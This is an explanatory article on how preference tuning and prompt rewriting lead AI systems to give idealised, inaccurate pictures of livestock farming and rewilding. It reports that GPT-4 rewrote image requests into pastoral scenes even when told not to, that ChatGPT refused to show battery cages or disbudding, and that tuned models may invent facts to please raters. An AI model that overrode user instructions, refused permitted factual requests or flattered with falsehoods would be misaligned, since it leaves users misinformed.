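# How preference-tuned language models represent specialised fields the public rarely sees

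## How preference tuning works, and where errors about unfamiliar fields can enter

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text. Companies rarely release the model straight after this first training. They train it further to give answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate more highly. This is called preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

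Preference tuning relies on people being able to recognise a good answer. That is a reasonable assumption for a poem or a polite email, but less so for fields that most people never see from the inside, such as livestock farming, hospital medicine or running a nuclear plant. Someone who has never been on a pig farm may find a wrong description of one convincing. They may even prefer it to the right one if it is an idealised answer, meaning one closer to what people wish were true of a field than to how the field works.

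### From raw text to a tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, describes the usual training process. The model first learns to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, much of it from the web. At this stage it continues text and does not really answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then ran on into fragments about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

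Developers then train the model on examples of questions paired with good answers, which teaches it the format of a conversation. Next, they collect preferences from raters, people who compare or score model answers. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Some interfaces offer a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training on it.

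Nobody can hire enough people to judge every answer a model produces during training, so the developers train a second model to imitate the raters. This reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The numbers have to fit a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean raters split evenly, a gap of 0.85 means about 70% of them choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90% do. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps match the choices raters made.

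This formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the other, and that sometimes both are wrong. The data also doesn't record why a rater chose an answer, so a choice made for accuracy looks the same as one made for length or friendliness. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery of the user among the biases that get into preference data this way.

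In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would chase the reward model's quirks into nonsense, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The goal is to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how much the drift costs. The problem has an exact solution. For each possible answer y,

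tuned probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r_y / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives the solution by rewriting the goal as the distance between the tuned model and this distribution, plus a term that tuning cannot change. The distance is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), a paper on tuning algorithms, gives the same preference formula, penalty and solution. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the model directly on the pairs, but it targets the same solution.

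### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how farmers in some country usually keep a certain animal, and a model can give either the true answer (indoors) or a pleasing false one (out on grass). Before preference tuning, the model gives the true answer 80% of the time. Few raters know the subject, and 70% of all raters prefer the false answer. Both percentages are invented.

To reproduce the 70%, the reward model must score the false answer higher than the true one by ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of the false answer relative to the true one by exp(0.85/0.5), which is (7/3)² or about 5.4. Those odds rise from 1 to 4 to 49 to 36, so the model now gives the false answer about 58% of the time, up from 20%.

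Tuning has not added or removed any information about farming. It has changed how often the model gives the true answer, which it still does 42% of the time.

| Raters' choices | β | False answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer the false answer | 1 | 37% |
| 70% prefer the false answer | 0.5 | 58% |
| 70% prefer the false answer | 0.25 | 88% |
| Raters split evenly | any | 20% |
| 70% prefer the true answer | 0.5 | 4% |

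If raters can check the facts, and 70% of them therefore choose the true answer, the same arithmetic reduces the false answer to about 4%. Raters who know nothing and guess at random, as in the row with an even split, do no harm because their errors cancel. Uninformed raters do damage only when most of them favour the same wrong answer. That seems more likely for a subject with strong popular images, such as farming, than for one people have no picture of.

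A minority of informed raters can be enough to stop the damage. If they always pick the true answer while the rest prefer the false one 70% of the time, raters choose the two answers equally often when about 29% of them are informed. Tuning improves the model if the informed share is higher than that and makes it worse if the share is lower.

Real tuning is messier because a question has countless possible answers, training stops before it reaches the exact solution, and a reward model learns general features of text as well as verdicts on single questions. Learning general features could increase or reduce errors about unfamiliar fields. Raters' preference for reassuring answers on one subject may carry over to subjects no rater saw, but so may a preference for careful answers.

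### Four places where an error can enter

When a chatbot gets a specialised field wrong, the error may come from facts missing from the training data, from idealised training data, from preference tuning, or from software that a company has added around the model. The formula helps to distinguish these sources because each affects a different part of it.

Missing facts produce a knowledge gap, meaning the model never learned the answer, as opposed to knowing it and not saying it. In the formula, the true answer starts with a probability near zero, and tuning can only multiply that probability. If the true answer starts at 0.1% in the example above and 70% of raters prefer it, its probability rises to only about 0.5%. Better raters would barely help, and a tester would expect the model to fail however the question is worded, both before and after tuning.

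The view that tuning draws out knowledge without adding any has support, but people dispute how widely it applies. In the philosophical paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) hold that feedback shapes how a model generates text but does not instil or correct actual knowledge. Lambert mostly agrees for light tuning. He thinks the view fails for the largest recent models, because their developers now devote a growing share of computing power to the later stages of training. It would therefore be rash to assume that a 2026 model learned everything it "knows" in the first stage.

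A model can also learn a flattering picture of a field from its training data. Picture books and advertisements idealise farms, for example, and a model trained on the web will have absorbed plenty of both. The false answer then starts out with a high probability, before any rater has seen it. Mistakes can also enter through the example answers that developers use to teach the conversational format, if the contractor writing them doesn't know the field.

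To tell whether an error comes from preference tuning, a tester needs to ask the same questions of the model from just before tuning and the model from just after. If the false answer becomes more common, and the reward model scores it above the true one, that is strong evidence that tuning caused the error. Comparing a raw model with a finished chatbot gives weaker evidence, because several kinds of training lie between the two. Some open models allow the before-and-after comparison, and Lambert has published a library of answers from successive training stages for such uses. With a commercial chatbot, an outsider usually sees only the end product.

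Added software can cause an error even when the model that gives the final answer is not at fault. The main example is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or alters the user's request before another model acts on it, as happened with ChatGPT's pictures of farms. The final model then responds to a different request from the one the user made. A tester can look for this by reading the rewritten request, or by sending the original wording straight to the final model and seeing whether the error goes away.

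These causes can also add to each other, because the model that rewrites the prompt has usually been preference-tuned itself and learned from the same web text as the other models.

### Whose judgements go in

The worked example depends on who the raters are. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. Developers buy the data from specialist vendors, and a fairly small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer gives the raters detailed instructions, but Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own tastes.

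Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect figures on raters from earlier papers. About half of OpenAI's raters came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, while Anthropic's were largely white. OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another, and their agreement rate was 76%, compared with 63% at Anthropic. These figures are too old to describe today's workforce, but the selection method is still instructive because raters who share a misconception will also agree with one another. Lodoen and Orchard also mention a research team that favoured raters whose choices matched those of experts, which is a much better filter for an unfamiliar field.

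Users also supply judgements when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. Lodoen and Orchard presume that these choices are used in later training, but Lambert says that this depends on the product, because some companies use the clicks only to compare models.

Specialists (people trained in or working in the field an answer is about) would be the obvious people to ask about medicine or farming, but they are scarce. Lambert notes that buyers have to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and those are the fields in which the laboratories have the most commercial interest.

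González Barman and colleagues argue for a wider mix of raters. They worry that raters may prefer a short, simple answer to a scientific question over an adequate one, and that a model may learn to make something up because raters mark down "I don't know". They also point out that no single group has all of a society's knowledge. Their diagnosis seems right to me, and the problem seems too common in practice to dismiss, but a broader panel would not solve it by itself.

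In the worked example, about 29% of raters had to know the facts before tuning stopped doing harm. A panel that mirrored the general public would contain far fewer livestock farmers or reactor operators than that, and the other raters would outvote them in a simple count. Giving more weight to reliable raters would help more, and González Barman and colleagues cite a study in which such a method improved accuracy even with some unreliable people in the group.

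Written principles replace many of the individual votes. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges which of two answers better fits a principle from a written list. One such principle is truthfulness. The judging model can apply it only as far as its knowledge goes, so gaps in that knowledge, or an idealised picture of a field, directly affect the tuning. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and, according to Lambert, has trained reasoning models such as o1 to consult written policies of this sort.

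Public consultation plays a small part, so models are not simply trained on "public values". Anthropic has experimented with principles that outside groups drew up, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found only one such exercise, and it was limited to people in the United States. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

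Laboratories have also stopped using preferences for part of their training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward only if the answer is right. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI coined the term in 2024 with their Tülu 3 models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. It suits mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. A question about how farmers keep their animals also has a right answer, but someone must first supply a reference standard, meaning an official statistic, accepted source or specialist judgement to check against.

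Rubrics are meant for the cases in between. For each question, a language model drafts a list of weighted criteria, and another model scores answers against it. In one scheme for science questions that Lambert reproduces, the drafting model works from a reference answer and lists 7 to 20 items. Each item has to be clear enough for a non-expert to apply. Lambert reports gains in factuality from such methods. They rely less on the rater's knowledge and more on that of whoever wrote the reference answer, which is an improvement if that person knows the field.

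### What people say they want

Survey evidence suggests that the public does not prefer pleasing errors, even if raters sometimes reward them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries, drawn from an existing dataset, PRISM. The survey asked people to imagine they were instructing an AI model and to describe in two to five sentences how it should behave.

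Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and safety at 21%. Many people also wanted a model to admit when it is unsure.

The people who asked for truth did not all mean the same thing by it. Most just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained themselves, some wanted all sides laid out so they could decide for themselves, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group pointed to science and peer review, and some wanted truths that are unpopular or that they thought political correctness had suppressed. These wishes can conflict. On a disputed farming practice, a model that follows official statistics would write a quite different answer from one that gives every side equal room, and each answer would satisfy some of these people. It is not obvious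 how a single reward score could account for all of them.

An idealised answer is hard to reconcile with most of these definitions. A rater may therefore vote for such an answer even though it goes against what they would ask for in a survey.

The 49% figure has limitations. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, and poorer countries were underrepresented. Their answers averaged 40 words, so the figure counts what came to mind first, and someone who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers into categories agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

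Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 conversations from the same dataset and checked the facts in them. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book title credited to a real author. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to show how often that happens, or how often any current chatbot errs, but it does show that users can want the truth and still fail to recognise it. One user who knew Italian comics very well kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and took the correct answers for propaganda.

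## Dairy and pig farms in ChatGPT's images

Farmers in industrialised countries keep most of their animals indoors with little space for each, though the popular image of livestock farming is of green fields.

For *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) requested 4,800 images of dairy and pig farms from DALL-E 3, then ChatGPT's image generator, and sorted them by whether the animals were outdoors or indoors. Almost all the images from ordinary requests showed animals outdoors. When the researchers stopped a language model from rewriting a simple request before it reached DALL-E 3, most of the images showed animals indoors.

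### How the test worked

GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, normally expanded a user's request into a detailed description, and DALL-E 3 drew the image from that description rather than from the user's own words. OpenAI used this rewriting to make images more detailed, to keep out public figures and brand names, and to show people with a range of skin tones. It admitted that the rewriting might introduce new biases. OpenAI described the rewriting in its documentation for programmers but, according to Sheng and colleagues, did not tell people who used the ChatGPT website or app.

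The researchers asked for each kind of farm in three ways. The "basic" prompt was "A dairy farm." or "A pig farm." The "typical" prompt added the word "typical." In the "reality" prompt, they imitated a conscientious citizen and asked for an image that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like" (or pig farms). They used each wording once without a location and once for each of three countries: the United States, Germany and New Zealand for dairy, and the United States, Spain and Australia for pigs.

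They then repeated every request with an extra instruction that OpenAI's documentation suggests for limiting the rewriting. The instruction ends "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". This gave them 48 prompts, and they generated 100 images from each. They sent each request separately, so no image could influence the next.

With the basic and typical prompts, the instruction worked 99% or 100% of the time. In those cases, GPT-4 passed on only the bare request, such as "A typical dairy farm", without the extra instruction. DALL-E 3 never received the instruction's odd wording, so that wording could not have changed the images.

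GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did the first round of sorting. It put a dairy image in the outdoor group if at least one cow was clearly on grass, even if others stood in a barn, and in the indoor group only if every visible cow was inside a building. For pig images, mud, dirt, straw and snow also counted as outdoor ground. Unclear images went into a third group. Sheng then looked at every image and changed 4.8% of the labels, or about 230. The most common correction was to images of animals in metal pens that GPT-4o had mistaken for indoor pens.

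This method counts a farm with one cow outside and twenty inside as outdoors. Sheng could also see GPT-4o's label while checking each image, and the paper reports no check by a second person. But neither problem could plausibly produce differences as large as those reported.

A more serious concern is that the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface rather than ChatGPT itself. Their figures describe what ChatGPT's users saw only if the app rewrote requests in much the same way as the interface did.

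### What the images showed

The table gives the results for requests that named no country, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prompt | Dairy, normal rewriting | Dairy, with instruction not to rewrite | Pigs, normal rewriting | Pigs, with instruction not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% outdoors | 60% indoors (50–70) | 99% outdoors (94–100) | 96% indoors (90–99) |
| Typical | 100% outdoors | 56% indoors (46–65) | 99% outdoors (94–100) | 82% indoors (74–89) |
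| Reality | 94% outdoors (88–98) | 77% outdoors (68–84) | 91% outdoors (84–96) | 81% outdoors (73–88) |

The change was largest for pigs. With rewriting, 99% of the basic images showed pigs outdoors, compared with at most 4% without it. Without rewriting, the pigs stood behind metal railings on concrete floors, and most of the cows reached their feed through metal barriers in a shed.

The fields in the images came from the prompts as GPT-4 rewrote them. It turned "A dairy farm." into a request for "a vast field of lush, green grass under a clear blue sky", with healthy cows grazing. It turned "A pig farm." into spotted pigs wallowing lazily in mud, with curly tails showing. According to Sheng and colleagues, pigs on modern farms rarely have intact curly tails because farmers remove them at birth.

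Asking ChatGPT to show farms as they really are barely helped. *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, a blog post about a talk Sheng gave to a class, reproduces in full one such prompt as rewritten by GPT-4. GPT-4 replaced the request for accuracy with a description of a typical dairy farm in the daytime, with Holstein cows on grass, a big red barn with white trim, and rolling hills. It also added a mixed group of men and women of diverse ethnic backgrounds, some of them milking the cows by machine. OpenAI wanted the rewriting to vary the people shown, but neither OpenAI nor the user had asked for the pasture.

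GPT-4 rewrote the reality prompts even when instructed not to, although its rewrites were shorter. The 77% and 81% in the bottom row of the table therefore do not show what DALL-E 3 would have drawn from the original words.

Even the indoor images were flattering. The animals were consistently clean and healthy, and the pigs had undocked tails. Sheng and colleagues measured only where the animals were, so they could count an image as realistic even if it left out much of what a farmer or vet would expect to see.

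### New Zealand and the fixed ideal

A system that had learned how each country farms would draw sheds for the United States, where fewer than 3% of milking cows have access to pasture, and grass for New Zealand, where about 99% do. If it applied one fixed ideal of farming to every country, it would draw pasture for them all.

With rewriting on, between 90% and 100% of the dairy images showed pasture, whatever the country or wording. This misrepresented the United States but was fairly accurate for New Zealand, only because farming there happens to match the ideal. GPT-4 did adapt the scenery to the country, often including eucalyptus trees in its descriptions of Australian pig farms. But the resulting images still had blue skies, rolling hills and wooden fences, although about 90% of Australian pigs have no outdoor access.

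The next table shows the results when the researchers named a country and suppressed the rewriting. The last column gives the figures Sheng and colleagues cite for real farms.

| Country and measure | Basic prompt | Typical prompt | Real farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cows on pasture | 4% (1–10) | 10% (5–17) | under 3% |
| Germany, cows on pasture | 6% (2–12) | 15% (9–23) | 50% in 2012, forecast to fall to 5% by 2025 |
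| New Zealand, cows on pasture | 29% (21–39) | 57% (47–67) | 99% |
| United States, pigs indoors | 95% (89–98) | 89% (82–94) | 98–99% |
| Spain, pigs indoors | 84% (76–90) | 75% (66–83) | 94.9% |
| Australia, pigs indoors | 76% (67–84) | 65% (55–74) | about 90% |

Suppressing the rewriting made the images of American dairy farms much more accurate and those of New Zealand dairy farms much less accurate. A New Zealander who used the instruction to get an accurate picture would have been misled more often than one who left the rewriting on.

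The reference standards in the last column vary in quality. The figure for American pigs comes from a US Department of Agriculture report on 2012, the Spanish one from a veterinary journal and the Australian one from the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. The German forecast dates from 2013, and Sheng and colleagues could not find current data, so the German images cannot really be judged accurate or inaccurate.

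It is not entirely clear how often an accurate image generator should show pasture. If 3% of cows have pasture, it could reasonably show pasture in 3% of its images, or never, since a "typical" farm is the common kind. For New Zealand, 29% and 57% are far too low by either standard. Sheng and colleagues avoid formal statistical comparisons because a single image cannot show that cows graze in summer and stay inside in winter.

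Sheng and colleagues point out that the three dairy countries come out in the right order once the rewriting is off. The pig countries do too. This suggests that DALL-E 3 had learned something about national differences, but overlapping intervals weaken the evidence. For dairy, the intervals for the United States and Germany overlap, and only New Zealand is clearly separate from the other two. For pigs, Spain's intervals overlap with those of both other countries, so the only clear gap is between the United States and Australia.

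Those gaps might not reflect knowledge of farming. In any large collection of captioned photographs, the words "New Zealand" probably accompany a lot of green hillsides. An image model that had learned this association would put more grass into its New Zealand farms even if it had learned nothing about how farmers there keep cows. One test would be to request something normally indoors, such as a car repair shop, in each country and see whether the New Zealand images also show it on grass.

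Adding the word "typical" made the images more pastoral in all eight comparisons without rewriting, six in the table above and two in the earlier one. This made the images of New Zealand cows more accurate, but those of American cows and of pigs in all three countries less accurate, whereas knowledge of typical farms should have made them more accurate. DALL-E 3 seems to have had its own, weaker version of the ideal, which "typical" brought out.

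### Did the image model know better?

Sheng and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 had knowledge of modern farming and that the prompt rewriting kept it out of the images. The evidence that the rewriting was responsible is strong, because the researchers changed only one thing, the effect was very large, and the rewritten prompts explicitly asked for the fields that then appeared. The failed instruction on the reality prompts is further evidence, since GPT-4's shorter descriptions led to somewhat fewer outdoor scenes.

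It is less clear that DALL-E 3 had learned how farmers keep pigs. The prompt "A pig farm." alone produced concrete and railings 96% of the time, so the model's training images must have included many such scenes. But this could come from the way people write captions. A news agency may well label a photo of a crowded shed "a pig farm", while someone who photographs two pigs in a meadow would probably write "pigs in a meadow". A model trained on such captions would link the phrase "pig farm" with sheds whether or not most pigs live in them. Its images would be accurate for the United States and Spain but would show too many sheds for a country where farmers mostly use pasture. The New Zealand dairy images fit that pattern.

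This distinction matters mainly if someone wants to use the unrewritten images as evidence of how a country farms. Either way, the information was in the model and the rewriting kept it out of the image.

The ideal may also come from the training images. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) looked at how farm animals appear in ImageNet, COCO and Open Images, three large public collections that developers use to train image software. They found cows, pigs and chickens mostly in free-range settings, and gave examples. They attributed the imbalance partly to the industry's secrecy and to laws in some places that deter people from filming inside farms. Pigs were a partial exception, because ImageNet's "hog" category also held many pictures of dead, bloodied and dismembered animals.

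To see whether this affected software, they tested five image-recognition models trained on ImageNet with 400 photos, 100 each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs. All five recognised the animals less often in factory farms, and for four of them the gap in accuracy was between 21% and 46%. Some of that gap may come from bars, crowding and poor light, which make any animal harder to recognise, although the researchers picked photos in which the animal was clearly visible. They predicted that image generators trained on collections like ImageNet would draw farms unrealistically.

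DALL-E 3's normal output fits the prediction, but idealised training images cannot be the main reason. If DALL-E 3 had learned only from images of pigs in fields, removing ChatGPT's prompt rewriting would have made no difference. OpenAI has not disclosed DALL-E 3's training data, so nobody outside the company can check how many of the images show pigs in sheds.

Training images could still explain the effect of the word "typical", the clean animals and the dairy images that were still set outdoors when prompts were not rewritten. They may matter more in other systems. Sheng and colleagues ran a small pilot with Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator that does not rewrite prompts, using ten images per prompt. They left it out of the main analysis because it mostly produced close-ups of one to three animals. But phrases such as "lush green" and "green pasture" were common in automatic descriptions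 of its images of typical dairy farms, so an image model can evidently put cows on grass without a language model.

Content filters are a third possible explanation. Around March 2024, ChatGPT refused to draw hens in battery cages, and when asked for just "a chicken farm" it drew an outdoor one. It also refused to show disbudding, the removal of a calf's horn buds, even with anaesthetic, because the subject was sensitive. Such refusals hide particular practices from people who ask about them, but they don't explain the main result, because DALL-E 3 drew indoor pigs hundreds of times from plain requests without being blocked. OpenAI may have instructed GPT-4 to avoid unpleasant scenes when rewriting prompts, but it has published only part of its rules for the rewriting.

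GPT-4 might have added the fields because it learned from web text full of idealised farms, because OpenAI instructed it to write attractive descriptions, or because preference tuning taught it that people like pleasant scenes. Sheng and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these explanations because they used only the finished model. They also didn't ask GPT-4 in writing how farmers keep pigs, which would have shown whether it had this information and left it out.

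It would help here too to count how many of an open model's rewritten descriptions mention pasture before and after preference tuning. Without that test, the farm images are good evidence that prompt rewriting can produce an idealised answer, but no evidence that preference tuning does.

Sheng and colleagues describe the pastoral images as disinformation, which they define as deliberately spreading false information. Their results don't show that anyone did this deliberately. They admit they can only speculate about why the indoor farms disappear, and a company could easily cause this by accident. OpenAI's own tests probably would not have revealed the problem. It checked whether DALL-E 3 followed instructions using 8,000 prompts from a public collection, of which 93 involved cows. Of those 93, 58 described pastoral scenes and only 6 had cows in indoor pens, while pigs appeared just once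 in the 8,000 prompts, as food.

The researchers also suggest that the pastoral images match what the public likes. Surveys show that people regard pasture as natural and caring and indoor housing as unhealthy or cruel. But someone who would prefer cows to live on grass may still want an accurate picture of where they live now. Sheng and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether people prefer realistic or pastoral images of farms from an AI. A simple test would be to show people both images for the same request, ask which is the better response, and then repeat the question after telling them how most farmers keep the animals. If people switched to the indoor image after learning this, their first choice would have been a false acceptance, meaning they had mistaken a wrong answer for a correct one.

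The researchers predict that the pastoral images will reduce trust in both AI companies and farmers once people find out, but they did not measure this.

### After DALL-E 3

Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same system. OpenAI told developers in its *Deprecation Reminder* that DALL-E 3 would shut down on 12 May 2026. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT itself would lose DALL-E on 30 August, and that the replacement, ChatGPT Images 2.0, was available to all users, including those with free accounts.

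The models for developers have changed even faster. In June 2026 OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would retire several successors to DALL-E 3, and recommended gpt-image-2 in their place. It has since changed the recommendation for one of those models to gpt-image-2.6-sunburst or gpt-image-2.6-flare.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the farm test on any of these models. The old percentages shouldn't be carried over to them, because both the image model and the language model that processes prompts for it are different. Repeating the test would not be hard, since Sheng and colleagues have published their images, data and code. A repeat would be most useful if the newer systems let researchers read the rewritten prompt and switch the rewriting off, including for requests that ask for reality.

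### Rewilded Britain in four chatbots

The closest thing to a more recent check is a study of a different land use, rewilding, which means letting natural processes take over a landscape again, often with the help of reintroduced animals such as beavers. In August 2025, Wartmann and Cary (2026, *Digital nature in the AI era*) asked ChatGPT (by then running on GPT-5), Copilot, Gemini and DeepAI to show what rewilding looks like in Scotland and in England. They kept one image per chatbot and country, eight in all, and analysed each closely.

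All four Scottish images had mountains and water, and the animals across the full set of eight included deer with large antlers, ponies, foxes and a Highland cow. Several had flowers in the foreground, and Copilot added golden light. None of the eight contained a person, a building, a fence or a footpath, or anything dead, rotting or being eaten. A couple showed hints of scrub, the thorny, untidy growth that often covers land when grazing stops.

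Eight images cannot show how often a chatbot leaves people out of rewilding images, and a differently worded prompt might have given different results, as Wartmann and Cary acknowledge. They also had no measured fact to compare the images with, as the share of cows on pasture provides for images of dairy farms. People disagree about what rewilding is, and most of it has not happened yet, so a picture without people could as easily be a forecast or a wish as a mistake.

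Their most interesting evidence is a comparison with 4,667 images from the websites and Instagram accounts of nine British rewilding organisations. Wartmann coded these images by hand, and they were idealised too. Beavers and red squirrels appeared often, but there was only one snake and one slow-worm. Dead deer were rare, although several of the organisations manage deer numbers. People appeared mostly as hikers, volunteers, schoolchildren or land managers, and hardly ever as residents at home.

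In this case the flattering picture comes partly from people who work in the field, so a developer who hired rewilding staff as raters, or trained a model on their photos, might still get a landscape just as tidy. Specialists usually know more than the public, but an organisation that needs donations has reasons not to show everything it knows.

The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Digital natures in the AI era* argues that such images shape what AI systems draw, because developers train the systems on existing material. That is plausible, but Wartmann and Cary did not trace any of the eight images to a source. The organisations and the chatbots could both be following older habits of landscape photography. The researchers also did not record whether a language model had rewritten their requests, which could have affected the images too.

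When asked why its English image had no people in it, ChatGPT replied that images of rewilding usually focus on landscapes and wildlife, and that leaving people out emphasises nature taking the lead. A chatbot's explanation of its own output is just more generated text, so this answer doesn't reveal how the image came about, even though it sounds reasonable.

Sheng and colleagues worry about a loop in which idealised AI images spread online and become training material for the next models. They cite Google's image results for baby peacocks, where AI-generated chicks that look nothing like real ones have displaced real photos. Nobody has shown this happening with farms or rewilded land, though most people would be no better at recognising an inaccurate image of a pig farm than one of a peacock chick.

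A user who already knows the subject can get a more accurate image. In *AI makes rewilding look tame*, Jeffries (2026), an ecologist at Northumbria University, shows a suitably messy image that Gemini produced from a long prompt listing blackthorn and hawthorn scrub, rotting logs, muddy wallows and an overcast sky. Jeffries concludes that people need to know what a rewilded landscape looks like before they can get a convincing picture of one.

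His prompt supplied all the ecological detail, so the result shows only that Gemini could draw what he described. The pig farm images are better evidence of what an image model has learned, because the prompt "A pig farm." didn't mention concrete or railings and DALL-E 3 drew them anyway.

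## Written answers about farm animals and crops

GPT-4 described green pastures in words before DALL-E 3 drew them, so chatbots might idealise farms in written answers too. Most tests of written answers have instead measured how much regard chatbots show for animals. These tests found euphemisms and double standards, but little evidence of false statements about how farms work. Chatbots do make many factual errors about crops, but most of these have little to do with public ideals.

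### Killing a pig and killing a dog

In *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026) looked for double standards between species in what language models write. In one of their three studies, they asked seven models to continue unfinished phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The animal was either farmed (a pig, cow or chicken) or not (a cat, dog or dolphin). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4. The last three tended to reply with stories, so the researchers also instructed them to stay factual.

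The researchers collected five answers to each prompt, giving 315 about farmed animals and 315 about the others. Two people who did not know the hypothesis marked each answer for objection, approval, neutral discussion, euphemism and rationalisation of violence. An answer could fall into several categories. The two markers agreed 98.4% of the time.

Answers about farmed animals contained euphemisms 67% of the time, compared with 12.7% for answers about cats, dogs and dolphins. They contained rationalisations 24.4% of the time, compared with 1.6%. The models went along with 54.9% of the prompts about farmed animals but refused 78.7% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to most prompts about farmed animals as well.

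Refusals probably explain some of the gap in euphemism, because a model that declines to discuss eating a dog has little occasion to use euphemisms. If the percentages count all answers and no refusal contained a euphemism, the 12.7% for cats, dogs and dolphins comes entirely from the 21.3% of answers that were not refusals, and about 60% of those contained a euphemism. The same calculation for farmed animals would give somewhat more than 67%, since models refused some of those prompts too, but the gap would still be much smaller. The gap in rationalisation shrinks less, to about 8% for cats, dogs and dolphins against at least 24.4% for farmed animals.

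The double standard is therefore clearest in what the models agree to write about and how often they justify it. The law may explain part of it, since many countries prohibit killing dolphins for food but none prohibits killing chickens.

### Soft wording and false statements

A tester can check a factual claim about farm animals against a reference standard, but assessing tone takes judgement. "Most American pigs live outdoors" is false whatever the tone. "The plant processes 2,000 pigs a day" is true if the plant kills that many, though a vet might object to the verb. The researchers' prompts in this study included the word "processing", which is ordinary language in the meat trade, so a model that repeated it was partly following the user.

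Soft wording can mislead even when every sentence is true. For example, an answer about slaughter that mentions only calm handling and trained staff could give a reader a false picture. To measure this, researchers would need to ask readers what they believed after reading the answer, but Jotautaitė and colleagues assessed only the text.

In another part of the same study, which came closer to testing facts, the researchers asked the models to respond to 15 common stereotypes about animals, including misconceptions and claims that animals lack minds or abilities. The models objected in 58.9% of answers and weighed up both sides in 40.4%. Only GPT-3.5 endorsed any of the stereotypes, in 5.3% of its answers. These results are somewhat reassuring about outright falsehoods, but presenting a misconception as one side of a debate does not really correct it.

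In a separate study, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 18 models 1,009 first-person statements, such as a remark about how durable the speaker's new buffalo-hide boots are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and three people checked them. On average, models classified 86% as speciesist, meaning that they discriminate against animals because of their species, but only 37% as morally wrong. Every statement in the set was speciesist, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the 86% is little evidence that models can tell speciesist statements from others. Models judged 54% of the statements about fur and 32% of those about food to be morally wrong, a ranking that roughly matches Western public opinion.

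Models' answers about animals can differ from public opinion. On a questionnaire that measures speciesism from 1 to 7, eight models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while the American public averaged about 3.6, so the models expressed more regard for animals than people did. But in dilemmas about two sinking boats, the same models were much more willing than people to save one human over many dogs or pigs, even a hundred. The researchers note that the models may have seen the questionnaires in training, which could explain some of these results.

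The researchers conclude that models have the relevant facts but evaluate the treatment of animals badly. This seems broadly right, but their tests asked little about farming itself, so a model could pass them and still be wrong about how many cows graze outdoors. They say they cannot identify the cause, but suspect both the training text and preference tuning. People in a society that eats pigs and keeps dogs as pets would bring the same double standard to the books they write and the model answers they rate.

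### Scoring truth separately from kindness

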